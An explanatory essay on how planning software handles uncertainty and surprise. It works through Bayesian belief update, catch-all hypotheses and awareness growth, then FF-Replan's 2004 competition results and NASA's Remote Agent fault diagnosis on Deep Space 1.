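# Can software cope with surprise? Planning under uncertainty, open worlds and human hypothesis revision

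## What counts as uncertainty and what counts as surprise

Planning under uncertainty is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions without being sure of their results. A planner works from a model, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities that link them. Designers write the model, and they always leave something out. Many systems also work in an open world, where things can happen that the designers did not represent. People use "uncertainty" for both the probabilities in the model and whatever the model lacks, but a method that handles the probabilities well may be no help when something outside the model happens.

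Suppose a delivery robot reaches a door that will not open. It could replan by taking the goods lift instead. Replanning means making a new plan from the observed situation without changing the model. Or it could try the handle and, from how the handle moves, shift its estimate of why the door is shut from "locked" towards "jammed". This is belief update, which moves probability among explanations already on the list. But perhaps the door is scenery painted on a wall, with a real handle attached, and that explanation is not on the list. Someone or something would have to add it, which is model revision. Model revision also covers new objects, actions and rules.

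The three can look the same to someone watching in the corridor, since the robot may turn round and take the lift in each case. The difference becomes visible the next morning, when a robot that only replanned returns to the same wall.

### Planning with stated odds

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a taken in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), which may be a cost. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, and not on how the system got there. Solving the process means finding a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy picks, in each state, the action that achieves the maximum in

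V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, V(s) is the total reward to expect from s onwards, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. This is probabilistic planning: choosing actions in advance when each has several possible outcomes with stated probabilities.

Suppose a push takes the robot one minute and opens the door nine times in ten, while the lift takes six minutes. Pushing until the door opens takes 1/0.9, or about 1.1 minutes on average, so the best policy is to push. If the push fails, the robot is still in the state "in front of a shut door", the same numbers apply, and the best new plan is to push again. This is true even after ten failures in a row, which have a probability of one in ten billion under the model. The calculation is correct, but the model treats each push as independent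 of the earlier ones, and replanning does not change the model.

A designer can avoid this trap by including "this door has failed today" in the state. Replanning is often all a task needs, and in 2004 a program that did little else won a probabilistic planning contest.

The more general remedy is to admit that the robot cannot see the state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process the state is hidden, and the model has two further parts: a set of observations, and the probability O(o | s′, a) of each observation o once action a has led to state s′. The program keeps a probability b(s) for every state, and after each action and observation it computes

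b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over the earlier states s carries the old probabilities forward through the action. The factor in front of the sum reweights them by how well each state fits the observation, and a final division makes them add up to 1. Plans now depend on these probabilities, so an action can be worth taking for what it reveals. For example, trying the handle doesn't deliver the parcel, but it may save ten minutes of pushing.

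### The handle turns

While the door stays as it is, the reweighting is simply Bayes' rule. For an explanation H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the explanation before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true. P(H | E) is the posterior. The denominator P(E) is the probability that the whole model assigned to the evidence, which is the sum of prior times likelihood over every explanation on the list.

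Suppose the robot's list contains two explanations: the door is locked, with a prior of 0.7, or jammed, with a prior of 0.3. The robot tries the handle, which turns freely. The probability of that is 0.1 if the door is locked and 0.6 if it is jammed. The observation therefore had a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25 under the model. The posterior is 0.07/0.25 = 0.28 for locked and 0.18/0.25 = 0.72 for jammed, so jammed is now the more probable explanation, but the list still contains the same two.

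A surprise is an observation to which the current model gave a low probability, or none. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon calls P(E) the "expectedness" of the evidence and treats it as the opposite of surprisingness. In information theory, the surprise of an observation is −log₂ P(E) bits, so the turning handle carried 2 bits, as much as two heads in a row from a fair coin.

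Evidence against a model comes from surprise beyond the amount the model predicts, not from a large number of bits alone. Twenty tosses of a fair coin produce twenty bits of surprise whatever the outcome, and because that is the amount expected, it gives no reason to doubt the coin. Before the robot tried the handle, the expected surprise was about 0.8 bits. The actual surprise was 2 bits, which is above average but not unusual.

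### An explanation that starts at zero

Now suppose the door really is painted on a wall. That explanation is not on the list, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero. A handle attached to no latch always turns freely, so the likelihood is 1, but the posterior is still 1 × 0/0.25 = 0.

The robot next runs a thin blade round the edge of the door and finds no gap anywhere. Suppose a locked door and a jammed door each produce this result one time in a thousand, when the blade slips. The surprise is about 10 bits, while the model's expected surprise was about a hundredth of a bit. Yet the posteriors stay at 0.28 and 0.72, because evidence that is equally unlikely under both explanations does not change the ratio between them. The program gives a jammed door a probability of 72 per cent although the robot is facing a solid wall. Later evidence cannot raise the wall's probability above zero,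 since zero times any likelihood is zero. If the blade could never slip, both likelihoods and therefore P(E) would be zero, and Bayes' rule would require a division by zero.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a person in the same position. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1 per cent of its dishes and a careless one 20 per cent. All five tests come back positive. If she started with equal priors, Bayes' rule makes the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But even a careless kitchen had only about a 0.03 per cent chance of infecting all five dishes, and the inspector begins to wonder whether the test strips were contaminated, a hypothesis her calculation did not include. It seems reasonable for her to adopt it without testing another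 dish, but standard Bayesian updating has no step for adding a new hypothesis.

### A reserve for "something else"

Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is never to assign a probability of zero or one to anything except logical falsehoods and truths. The standard way to follow it is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". Salmon credits this idea to Abner Shimony, who called the extra option the catch-all hypothesis. Shimony reasoned that science is difficult and that the right theory has often been one nobody had yet conceived, so scientists should give fairly low priors to the theories they have and a fairly high one to the catch-all.

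A reserve of this kind removes the zero, but it also needs a likelihood. If the robot has a reserve of 0.05, its other priors scale down to 0.665 and 0.285. The probability that the handle turns freely under "something else" depends on what the something else is. It is 1 for a door painted on a wall and 0 for a door whose handle someone has glued in place. With no explanation named, it could be anything in between, so the posterior for "something else" could be anything from 0 to about 0.17. Once the blade has found no gap, the range runs from 0 to more than 0.99. After two observations, one of them extraordinary, the robot could therefore be nearly certain that its list is wrong or certain that it is right, depending on the likelihoods it assumes.

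Salmon called this the "utter intractability of the likelihood on the catchall". The catch-all contains every theory that nobody has thought of, including the brilliant ones, and to say how well it predicts a given observation one would have to guess the future history of science. His way round is to stop asking how probable any theory is outright and to compare only the named ones:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [ P(H₁) / P(H₂) ] × [ P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂) ]

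The denominator P(E) cancels, so the comparison doesn't depend on what the catch-all hypothesis contains. In the door example, the odds of jammed to locked are 18 to 7.

This is sound, but the robot needs to detect when both named explanations are failing, and a ratio between them cannot show that. Salmon's own historical account includes an example. In the nineteenth century the physicist David Brewster found dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain them. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong by then, and the explanation came only with the overthrow of classical physics.

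One could instead try to list every possible explanation at the outset. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a scheme that gives each hypothesis H the prior 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A painted-door hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe would start with a probability of about one in a million, and evidence that favoured it over its rivals by 20 bits would bring it to roughly even odds. Explanations contrived to fit the data get lower priors because they need longer programs. In theory, this scheme removes the zero-prior problem. But no program can compute K in general, so no robot can use the full list, and in practice designers write down only a few explanations.

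De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that philosophers have been too quick to discard the catch-all. Her example is a person who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems and who has never heard of short stories. De Canson holds that learning of short stories lets this person tell apart possibilities that were already present but undivided, without enlarging the space of possibilities. That may well be the right account of a rational mind, but an engineer who has to enter a likelihood for the undivided part still has no data to base it on.

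### When the list grows

Economists and philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a possibility that one had not considered before. Karni and Vierø (2013) built a theory of choice around it in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They observe that in ordinary Bayesian learning the set of possibilities only shrinks, because evidence rules out possibilities and never adds new ones. In their theory, a state assigns a consequence to every action, so two actions (push, pull) and two consequences (opens, stays shut) make four states. If the robot's designers learn of a third consequence, that the handle comes off, the number of states rises to nine.

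The theory also covers cases where people know about an action and a result but discover a new link between them. Karni and Vierø give an example from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, when doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever, but they gave no probability to the bowls causing the fever.

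How should the numbers move when the list grows? Karni and Vierø's rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

The newcomer takes its share from all the old entries in proportion.

Wenmackers and Romeijn reach a similar rule using a catch-all hypothesis, whose prior and likelihood they leave as symbols without values. When a new hypothesis is formulated, they split it off from the catch-all, give it a prior retroactively, and work out what the old evidence implies for it. In the inspector's case, contaminated strips make five positive results certain, so with equal priors the new hypothesis is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) uses Lindley's phrase "extending the conversation" for the same process of adding a model and recalculating.

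In the robot's case, a technician walks past after the blade test and says that the door is painted on the wall. We give that explanation a retroactive prior of 0.01 and scale down the priors of the other two to make room.

| | At the start | Handle turns freely | Blade finds no gap | Technician names the third explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.007 |
| Jammed | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.017 |
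| Painted on a wall | not listed | not listed | not listed | 0.976 |
| Surprise of the observation | | 2 bits | 10 bits | |

The robot made no new observation between the last two columns. The probabilities changed because the evidence it already had supported the newly added hypothesis, and the ratio of locked to jammed stayed at 7 to 18.

Whether they should always keep it is in dispute. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that the rule is compelling under its advocates' assumptions but deny that it is a general requirement of rationality. A new possibility can change how the old ones relate to each other, so there is no clean line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't. In the door example, suppose the technician explains that the building is a film studio. Doors on a set seldom have working locks, so "locked" should become less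 likely relative to "jammed" as well as to the painted wall.

A defender of the rule can answer that the technician delivered two pieces of news, a new possibility and some ordinary evidence about locks. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) models the change this way, as an expansion of awareness followed by conventional updating. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but divides them differently. In his account, an agent first revises the set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the revised set. He thinks philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they settle any rule for the second. Mahtani, in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. The economists Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have loosened even their own model, allowing a discovery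 to rule out old possibilities while it adds new ones.

Open-mindedness can also weaken a mathematical guarantee. If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses contains the true one, her predictions are guaranteed to come to agree with it as data accumulate. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021), Sterkenburg and de Heide show that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses this guarantee, because false hypotheses could keep arriving endlessly, each tailored to the data already in. Sterkenburg and de Heide's repaired version preserves a form of the guarantee by denying a new hypothesis any credit for fitting old evidence. The inspector wanted to give her contaminated-strips hypothesis that same credit.

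All of these replies assume that somebody has already thought of the new explanation. Wenmackers and Romeijn say explicitly that the decision to introduce a new theory lies outside their model. They say the usual prompt is evidence that every listed hypothesis made very improbable, when better-fitting evidence had seemed possible. A program can check for that, and the 10 bits at the door would exceed any sensible threshold. A program can also prepare in advance. Karni and Vierø (2016) model decision-makers who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and who choose accordingly. A designer could build in the same caution by having the robot call for help whenever its surprise is far higher than its model predicts. Such an alarm detects that the list of hypotheses is wrong but does not add new ones. The inspector thought of the new explanation herself, and experiments have measured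 how often people manage to do this.

So when a system meets a surprise, whether it is a contest planner or a driverless taxi, we should ask whether the plan, the weights on known explanations, or the list of explanations changed. We should also ask who noticed that something was wrong and who supplied the new explanation. At the painted door, the robot could have detected the problem from its own calculations, but the technician supplied the explanation.

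## A replanner that won a contest in probabilistic planning

The International Planning Competition is a contest in which research groups run their planning programs on the same unseen problems. In 2004 it added a track for actions with uncertain outcomes. Seven teams entered ten planners, most of which solved Markov decision processes. The overall winner, FF-Replan, removed all the probabilities from each problem before planning.

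Younes, Littman and colleagues, who ran the track, also ranked FF-Replan first when they counted only how often each planner reached the goal. Its designers, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), conceded in *FF-Replan* that the approach was something of a strawman and hoped their description would soon lead to its "dethroning".

### How FF-Replan works

The organisers wrote the problems in a language called PPDDL, which lists the possible effects of each action with a probability for each. In Blocksworld, for example, a program has to stack blocks into towers. Picking up a block works three times in four, and otherwise the block slips and falls on to the table. FF-Replan handles such a problem in five steps:

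1. Replace each uncertain action with one or more actions whose effects are certain. This is called determinization.
2. Give the simplified problem to FF, a classical planner, which means one that assumes every action has a single known effect. FF returns a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.
3. Work through that sequence and store each state it should pass through, together with the action to take there.
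4. Carry out the next action and observe the state that results.
5. If that state is in the store, take the action listed for it. If not, return to step 2 and plan from the observed state.

The last two steps are a simple form of execution monitoring, which means comparing what happens with what the plan predicted. FF-Replan compares complete states, which is easy in a simulation. On a real robot, readings nearly always differ a little from the prediction, and most differences don't matter, so designers have to choose which ones should trigger a new plan. Viam's *Replanning behavior by method*, in the manual for a commercial robot-control system, warns that only the detectors the user has configured contribute to replanning, so data from any other sensor never reach the planner while the robot is moving.

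There are two common ways to carry out step 1. The version of FF-Replan that won the contest kept only the most likely outcome of each action. This suits Blocksworld, where the most likely outcome is the intended one, but it failed completely on Zeno Travel, a problem about flying passengers between cities. An attempt to finish boarding succeeds only one time in twenty, so the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. Nobody can board in the simplified problem, so no plan exists.

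A later version turns every outcome into a separate action, so FF can pick "finish boarding" and ignore "nothing happens". It can also pick a useful accident. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, but a slip does it in one, and Yoon and colleagues suspect that FF found plans faster because it could include slips in them.

The states that trigger replanning are "unexpected" only because determinization removed the outcomes that lead to them, such as a slip, from the model FF-Replan plans with. In the contest's model, a slip has a probability of 0.25, so it carries 2 bits of surprise, as the turning door handle did, and gives no reason to doubt that model.

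### The scores

Each planner attempted each of twenty problems thirty times. Fourteen of the problems came from Blocksworld or Boxworld, a delivery problem in which one truck journey in five ends in the wrong city. The table gives the results Yoon and colleagues report for both versions of FF-Replan and for mGPT, the runner-up. They ran the later version of FF-Replan themselves after the contest.

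| | FF-Replan as entered | Later version | mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld and Boxworld: problems solved in all 30 runs, out of 14 | 12 | 14 | 5 |
| Exploding Blocksworld: successful runs out of 30 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Fileworld | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Tyres, no breakdown service | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Tyres, with breakdown service | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Towers of Hanoi with dropped disks | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Zeno Travel | 0 | 30 | 30 |

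FF-Replan won on the first row. When Younes and colleagues ranked the planners on only the other six problems, a different planner came first and FF-Replan fell well behind. Another Purdue entry used rules that people had written by hand for Blocksworld and Boxworld, and it solved all fourteen problems in those domains in every run. The human contribution in this contest was advice given beforehand for domains the advisers had already seen.

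### A flat tyre on the short road

The weakness is clearest in a problem about flat tyres. Suppose a car can reach a town by either of two roads. Each move has a 0.5 chance of causing a flat, and a car with a flat can't move until the driver fits a spare. The car carries no spare. The short road takes three moves, with no spares at either of its two stops. The long road takes five moves, with a spare at each of its four stops. A flat on arrival in the town does no harm.

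A probabilistic planner can work backwards from the town. At the second stop on the short road, a car with sound tyres has a chance of success of 1. At the first stop the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and at the start it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On the long road the chance is 1 throughout, so the planner takes that road. If the short road had ten stops without spares, the chance of getting through would be 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001.

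The later version of FF-Replan splits each move into two actions, "move and keep the tyres sound" and "move and get a flat". Three actions of the first kind make the shortest plan, so the car sets off on the short road. It would do the same whether the chance of a flat were one in a million or 99 in 100, because the simplified problem leaves out the probabilities.

Three times out of four, the car then gets a flat at a stop with no spare. FF-Replan finds that this state is not in its store and calls FF again, but the car is in a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Replanning can't help because the decision that mattered came at the fork, and there is no sign of trouble until the car is in the dead end. The model was correct and included the 0.5 probability, but FF-Replan had discarded it.

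In the contest's tyre problem, each move had a 0.15 chance of causing a flat. Younes and colleagues calculated that a replanner would take the direct nine-move route and succeed with probability 0.85⁹, or about 0.23. A route that collected spares would succeed with probability just over 0.57. FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 runs, or 0.23.

Even the best route in that problem often ends in failure. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) point out in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that unavoidable dead ends are common where actions can fail or resources can run out. A planner then cannot guarantee reaching the goal, but it can try to maximize the chance of doing so.

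A second version of the problem let the driver phone a breakdown service, which removed every dead end. FF-Replan reached the town in all thirty runs, but each call deducted 100 points, as many as reaching the town earned. Younes and colleagues put the expected score of the direct route with calls at −29. The best strategy, which was to collect spares and give up after a flat with no spare, scored just under 45.

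### Problems in which the odds matter

FF-Replan's success led some to suggest that replanning might be all that probabilistic planning needs. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, replied by defining a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, in which determinization loses information that a planner needs. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal guide to their argument, gives three conditions:

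- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where the paths separate, the choice of action affects which one the agent ends up on, so that the outcome isn't only a matter of luck.
- There is a dead end that the agent can make more or less likely by its choice of action, at a point where either choice still leaves some chance of reaching the goal.

The two roads meet all three conditions. Ordinary Blocksworld fails the third because the worst that can happen is a dropped block, and Boxworld has no dead ends either. So most of the 2004 contest tested whether a planner could find a path quickly and recover from small accidents, and FF-Replan does both very well.

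Little and Thiebaux's smallest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back, but climbing down without it carries a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action treats the climb as safe. So does a planner that turns every outcome into a separate action and looks for the shortest plan.

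A cleverer simplification gives each outcome a cost of −log₂ of its probability. The successful climb then has a cost of 0.74 bits and the call for help has a cost of 0, so the planner calls for help. But this fails on the two roads. Every move there has two outcomes, each with a probability of 0.5 and therefore a cost of 1 bit. The total is 3 bits for the short road and 5 for the long road, so the planner again takes the short road. The total reflects the probability of only one exact sequence of outcomes. All 32 possible sequences on the long road reach the town, but a classical plan includes only one of them.

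The criteria show where ignoring the probabilities does harm, but a planner that uses the probabilities may still do no better in practice. The organisers designed exploding Blocksworld to make replanners fail. Each time the program puts down a block that has not yet exploded, the block has a 0.3 chance of exploding and destroying whatever is underneath. The best strategy succeeds 49 per cent of the time. FF-Replan succeeded in only 3 of 30 runs, but no other entrant succeeded in any.

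FF-Replan also did well on the next contest's problems. *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) lists four official teams, and FF-Replan is not among them. Yoon and colleagues ran their later version on the same problems, and it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine domains. Five of those domains had dead ends. They credit its speed. On the tyre problems it averaged 0.05 seconds per successful run, while a rival with almost the same success rate averaged 43 seconds. They also admit that many of the problems were easier than they looked and that in some of the tyre problems the car was lucky.

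### Putting some of the odds back

Later planners tried to keep that speed without ignoring the probabilities. Yoon and colleagues themselves proposed hindsight optimization. The program randomly fixes in advance how every action will turn out, makes a classical plan for that imagined future, and repeats this many times. It then takes the action that most often comes first in those plans. In the two-road example, a quarter of the imagined futures have no flat at either stop on the short road, and the plans for those futures take it. The plans for the other three-quarters take the long road, so the program does too.

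Voting can favour a risky action, however, because it counts how often an action is best but not how much is lost when it isn't. If the chance of a flat were 0.1, the short road would be clear in 81 per cent of the futures and would win the vote, although it fails about one time in five and the long road never does. Averaging the costs over the futures fixes this, provided that failure has a high enough cost. The averages are still too optimistic, because each plan is made with knowledge of a future that a real driver could not foresee.

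A planner can also look ahead a short way using the full probabilities. Yoon and colleagues built a prototype that simulates each possible first action many times, lets FF-Replan choose all the later actions, and compares the average results. It did significantly better than FF-Replan alone on the 2006 exploding Blocksworld problems. RFF, which won the 2008 contest, uses FF to plan for likely deviations before it starts acting, and keeps adding plans until it is unlikely to reach a state it has no plan for.

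Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, study how to choose a simplification. In one well-known tyre problem, a program can find the best route by planning as if every move will cause a flat. The same assumption works on the two roads, because it leaves no plan that uses the short road. Their program tries different simplifications on small problems and uses the best one on larger problems of the same kind.

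It can also allow for a fixed number of exceptions, using the full probabilities until that many have occurred and the simplified model after that. In the two-road example, allowing one exception is enough for the program to find that a flat tire on the short road leads to a dead end, so it takes the long road. Pineda and Zilberstein report that their planner beat the best existing ones on several contest benchmarks.

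Schmalz notes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that even state-of-the-art replanners cannot guarantee that their solution will reach the goal. The paper proposes a planner that uses techniques from operations research to provide such guarantees.

### When the state is hidden

A replanner can also do badly where there are no dead ends. *POrTAL* (Conway, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to bring a cup to an office kitchen. The cup is on a desk with probability 0.8 and already near the kitchen with probability 0.2. FF-Replan plans for the more likely place and goes to the desk. Suppose the trip there and back takes 40 steps and a look at the kitchen table on the way out takes 2. Looking first takes 2 + 0.8 × 40 = 34 steps on average, while going straight to the desk takes at least 40.

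The calculation is easy with two possible places, but exact planning with hidden states quickly becomes impractical. The best action depends on everything the robot has done and observed, so a plan becomes a tree that branches at every observation. With three actions and two possible observations, a ten-step plan has 1,023 decision points, so there are 3 to the power 1,023 different plans, a number with 489 digits.

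There is a proof that no shortcut works for every problem, even in the easier case where the planner can see the state, so the argument doesn't rest on the large number of candidates alone. Pineda and Zilberstein cite the result that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete for problems written in a compact form. This means that for any algorithm there are problems on which the running time grows exponentially with the length of the description. Planning with hidden states is at least as hard, because it includes the visible state as the special case in which the observation reveals everything.

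Planners therefore approximate. POMCP, an established method, represents uncertainty about the current state as a collection of sampled states and builds a search tree by simulating many possible futures from them. Given enough time it converges on the best policy, but it starts by trying every action at each point in the search, and a robot may have only a few seconds to plan. POrTAL combines this kind of tree with FF-Replan's shortcut. It samples one possible state, such as "the cup is on the desk", uses a classical planner to find a complete plan, and adds that plan to the tree as a branch. It then marks the points where an observation, such as an empty desk, could contradict the plan, and plans again from those points before the robot moves.

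Conway and colleagues found that, with limited computing time, POrTAL generally reached the goal in fewer steps than FF-Replan or POMCP, especially when uncertainty was moderate. In these tests, the locations of objects were uncertain, but the effects of actions were not. The researchers acknowledge that relying on classical plans may cause POrTAL to miss better actions. It seems especially likely to miss actions that are useful only for the information they provide. For example, if a classical planner assumes that a door is jammed, trying the handle to check serves no purpose in its plan.

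### Outcomes that nobody listed

In the 2004 contest, one PPDDL file supplied both the planner's model and the simulator's rules. The file listed every slip, flat tyre and explosion with its probability, so no planner could encounter an event missing from the file. The contest measured how well programs handle given probabilities, and its results don't show whether those programs could cope with an open world.

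Suppose a flood has washed away a bridge on the long road, and the file contains no bridges or floods. The car tries to move to the next stop and stays where it is, its tyres intact. FF-Replan has already stored that state with the action "move to the next stop", so it doesn't replan and keeps trying the same move. A planner that used all the probabilities would do the same, like the robot that kept pushing the shut door. The cup robot would get stuck in a different way if someone had put the cup in a cupboard that wasn't on its list. Once it had checked the desk and the kitchen table, none of its sampled states would fit what it had seen.

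Lang and Toussaint (2010), in *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules*, use a model that partly allows for this. Each rule lists the usual outcomes of an action and adds a "noise outcome", which stands for everything else that might happen. In their example, a robot arm grabs a blue cube and pushes every other object off the table. The program learns its rules from experience, so it can estimate how often none of the listed outcomes occurs and avoid actions for which that happens often. This improves on the catch-all hypothesis, for which nobody could supply a likelihood. But the noise outcome doesn't describe what the table will look like afterwards, so the robot can't plan for it. It can only look at the table once the objects have fallen and make a new plan with the same rules.

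## A spacecraft that diagnosed its own faults

In May 1999, a NASA program called Remote Agent controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of five days, when the spacecraft was more than 60 million miles from Earth, according to NASA. Controllers usually send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals and let it choose the commands. When a piece of equipment seemed to fail, the program determined which part was at fault before choosing a response. The contest planners of 2004, five years later, reacted to bad outcomes without looking for their causes.

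*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the mission team's own report, describes the software's three main parts. The first is a planner, which turns goals such as "thrust the engine for at most 12 hours" into a schedule of tasks. For example, checking the probe's course requires photographs of asteroids, so the planner adds the turns that point the camera at them and keeps the engine off in the meantime. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on board. The second part, the executive, breaks the tasks into commands, sends them at the right moments and checks the results. The third, a diagnosis program called Livingstone, receives a copy of every command along with the sensor readings and infers the hardware's condition.

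If a task goes wrong, the executive first tries repairs from Livingstone that leave the plan intact. If every repair fails, it discards the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and has the planner make a new plan that allows for the broken part.

### How Livingstone found a fault

Livingstone's model lists the possible conditions, or modes, of each component. A thruster valve can be nominal, stuck closed or "unknown". A switch has seven modes, including stuck on and stuck off. The model's twelve switches together have nearly 14 billion combinations of modes, so no program could check every combination in the time available.

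The method, known as model-based diagnosis, applies Bayes' rule to candidates, each of which assigns a mode to every component. If components fail independently, a candidate's prior is the product of the prior probabilities of its modes. *Statistically Optimal Configuration Management*, a University of Washington lecture slide, sets the likelihood of the sensor readings at 1 if the candidate implies them and 0 if it contradicts them, and puts a question mark if it does neither. For that case, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture assumes that all the readings a candidate allows are equally likely.

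The search starts with the most probable candidate, in which every part has carried out its commands. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) explains how the program avoids checking most of the others. When a candidate contradicts the readings, the program finds a conflict, which is a set of modes that cannot all hold together, and skips every other candidate that contains it. The readings are coarse, such as "high", "low" or "nominal", so the logic is fast and small errors in the numbers don't matter.

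Suppose the executive commands a thruster valve to open and no thrust appears. The command goes through a control unit called the valve driver, which sometimes hangs. In the model shown in *Encoding Device Behavior*, a hung driver passes nothing on to the valve. For illustration, assume that the prior probability is 0.03 for a hung driver and 0.01 for a valve stuck closed. For simplicity, assume also that the sensors work correctly and nothing else can break.

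| Driver when the command was sent | Valve | Prior | After no thrust | After a reset fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 0.9603 | 0 | 0 |
| Hung | Working | 0.0297 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Working | Stuck closed | 0.0097 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Hung | Stuck closed | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The first candidate predicts thrust, so the readings rule it out. The conflict is the assumption that the driver and the valve are both working. A hung driver is now the most probable explanation, and Livingstone looks for the lowest-cost command that would restore thrust. Another slide, the University of Washington's *Markov models*, assigns a cost of 1 to a reset and 2 each to turning a driver off and turning it on again. Livingstone recommends a reset, and the executive sends it.

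If there is thrust after the reset, the spacecraft continues with its plan. If there is none, and a reset always revives a hung driver, the valve must be stuck, whether or not the driver had also hung. The reset therefore helped diagnose the fault as well as being an attempted repair, although the program chose it only because it used few resources.

No command could free a stuck valve on Deep Space 1, but the attitude control software, which keeps the spacecraft pointing the right way, could switch to a mode that compensated for the loss of any one thruster. Turns then took longer. Muscettola and colleagues describe how the executive reports such a loss to the planner, which rebuilds the schedule if the longer turns no longer fit. The whole sequence is a belief update, followed by replanning if necessary, and both explanations were on the list before the valve was commanded to open.

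### A catch-all for each component

The "unknown" mode is consistent with any reading, so Livingstone can infer that a component has failed even when its behaviour fits none of its listed modes. The eight thrusters had no other failure mode, so if a sensor showed the valve open and propellant flowing but there was no thrust, Livingstone could diagnose the thruster's mode as "unknown".

The unknown mode is a more practical form of the catch-all hypothesis. Livingstone doesn't need the exact likelihood that Salmon thought nobody could supply. It gives the unknown mode a low prior and lets it allow any behavior, so the mode usually comes into play only when better explanations have failed. Because each component has its own unknown mode, Livingstone can still locate the fault, which is often enough to plan around it.

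The designers used the same reasoning to keep the list of named faults short. A switch may stick because its driver has failed or because a current surge has welded it shut, but Bernard and colleagues saw no need to distinguish causes that produce the same behaviour and call for the same recovery. This seems right for someone running a spacecraft, where an explanation is worth adding if it would change what the software does next.

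Some parts had no catch-all fault mode. The model gave the three power buses, which distribute electricity, only a normal operating mode, because the designers considered a bus failure too unlikely and too fatal to include. If a bus had failed, the search would have had to attribute the readings to faults in other parts.

A diagnosis program can also discard an explanation it once considered. Tracking every possible history of a spacecraft is impractical, so the program keeps only the likelier ones, and later readings may contradict all of those. *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking* (Kurien and Nayak, 2000) describes a program that then revises its earlier assumptions about what happened. This recovers explanations that the model already allowed but doesn't create new ones.

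### The faults that the team arranged

The team could not count on real hardware failing when needed, so it simulated failures by feeding Remote Agent false sensor readings. In the first simulation, the planner had scheduled the camera to be turned off, but the readings showed its power switch still on. The executive tried all of Livingstone's recommended repairs, and Livingstone then diagnosed the switch as permanently stuck. The planner produced a new plan with the camera left on. In flight on 17 May, Remote Agent produced the intended diagnosis and new plan.

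The team also used the simulated fault to keep Remote Agent from turning the camera off. Mission managers were worried about the thermal effects of turning it off after each use and had told the team not to do it, so the team kept the false readings in place for the whole run.

The test scenarios contained three other kinds of fault:

- **A failed sensor.** Livingstone's model treated sensors as parts that can break, so a false reading was one of the possible explanations for an odd result.
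- **A loss of communication with a device on the data bus.** The prescribed repair was to reset the device's terminal.
- **A thruster valve stuck closed.** From an error in the spacecraft's orientation, Livingstone could infer that one of a particular pair of valves had stuck, but not which one. It recommended a control mode that would work in either case.

A second run on 21 May included three failure scenarios, and Bernard and colleagues report that the experiment had met all its objectives by the end of that run. These results show that the method worked in real time on a real spacecraft's computer. They are weaker evidence that it could cope with surprise, because the people who wrote the list of faults also chose which ones to simulate.

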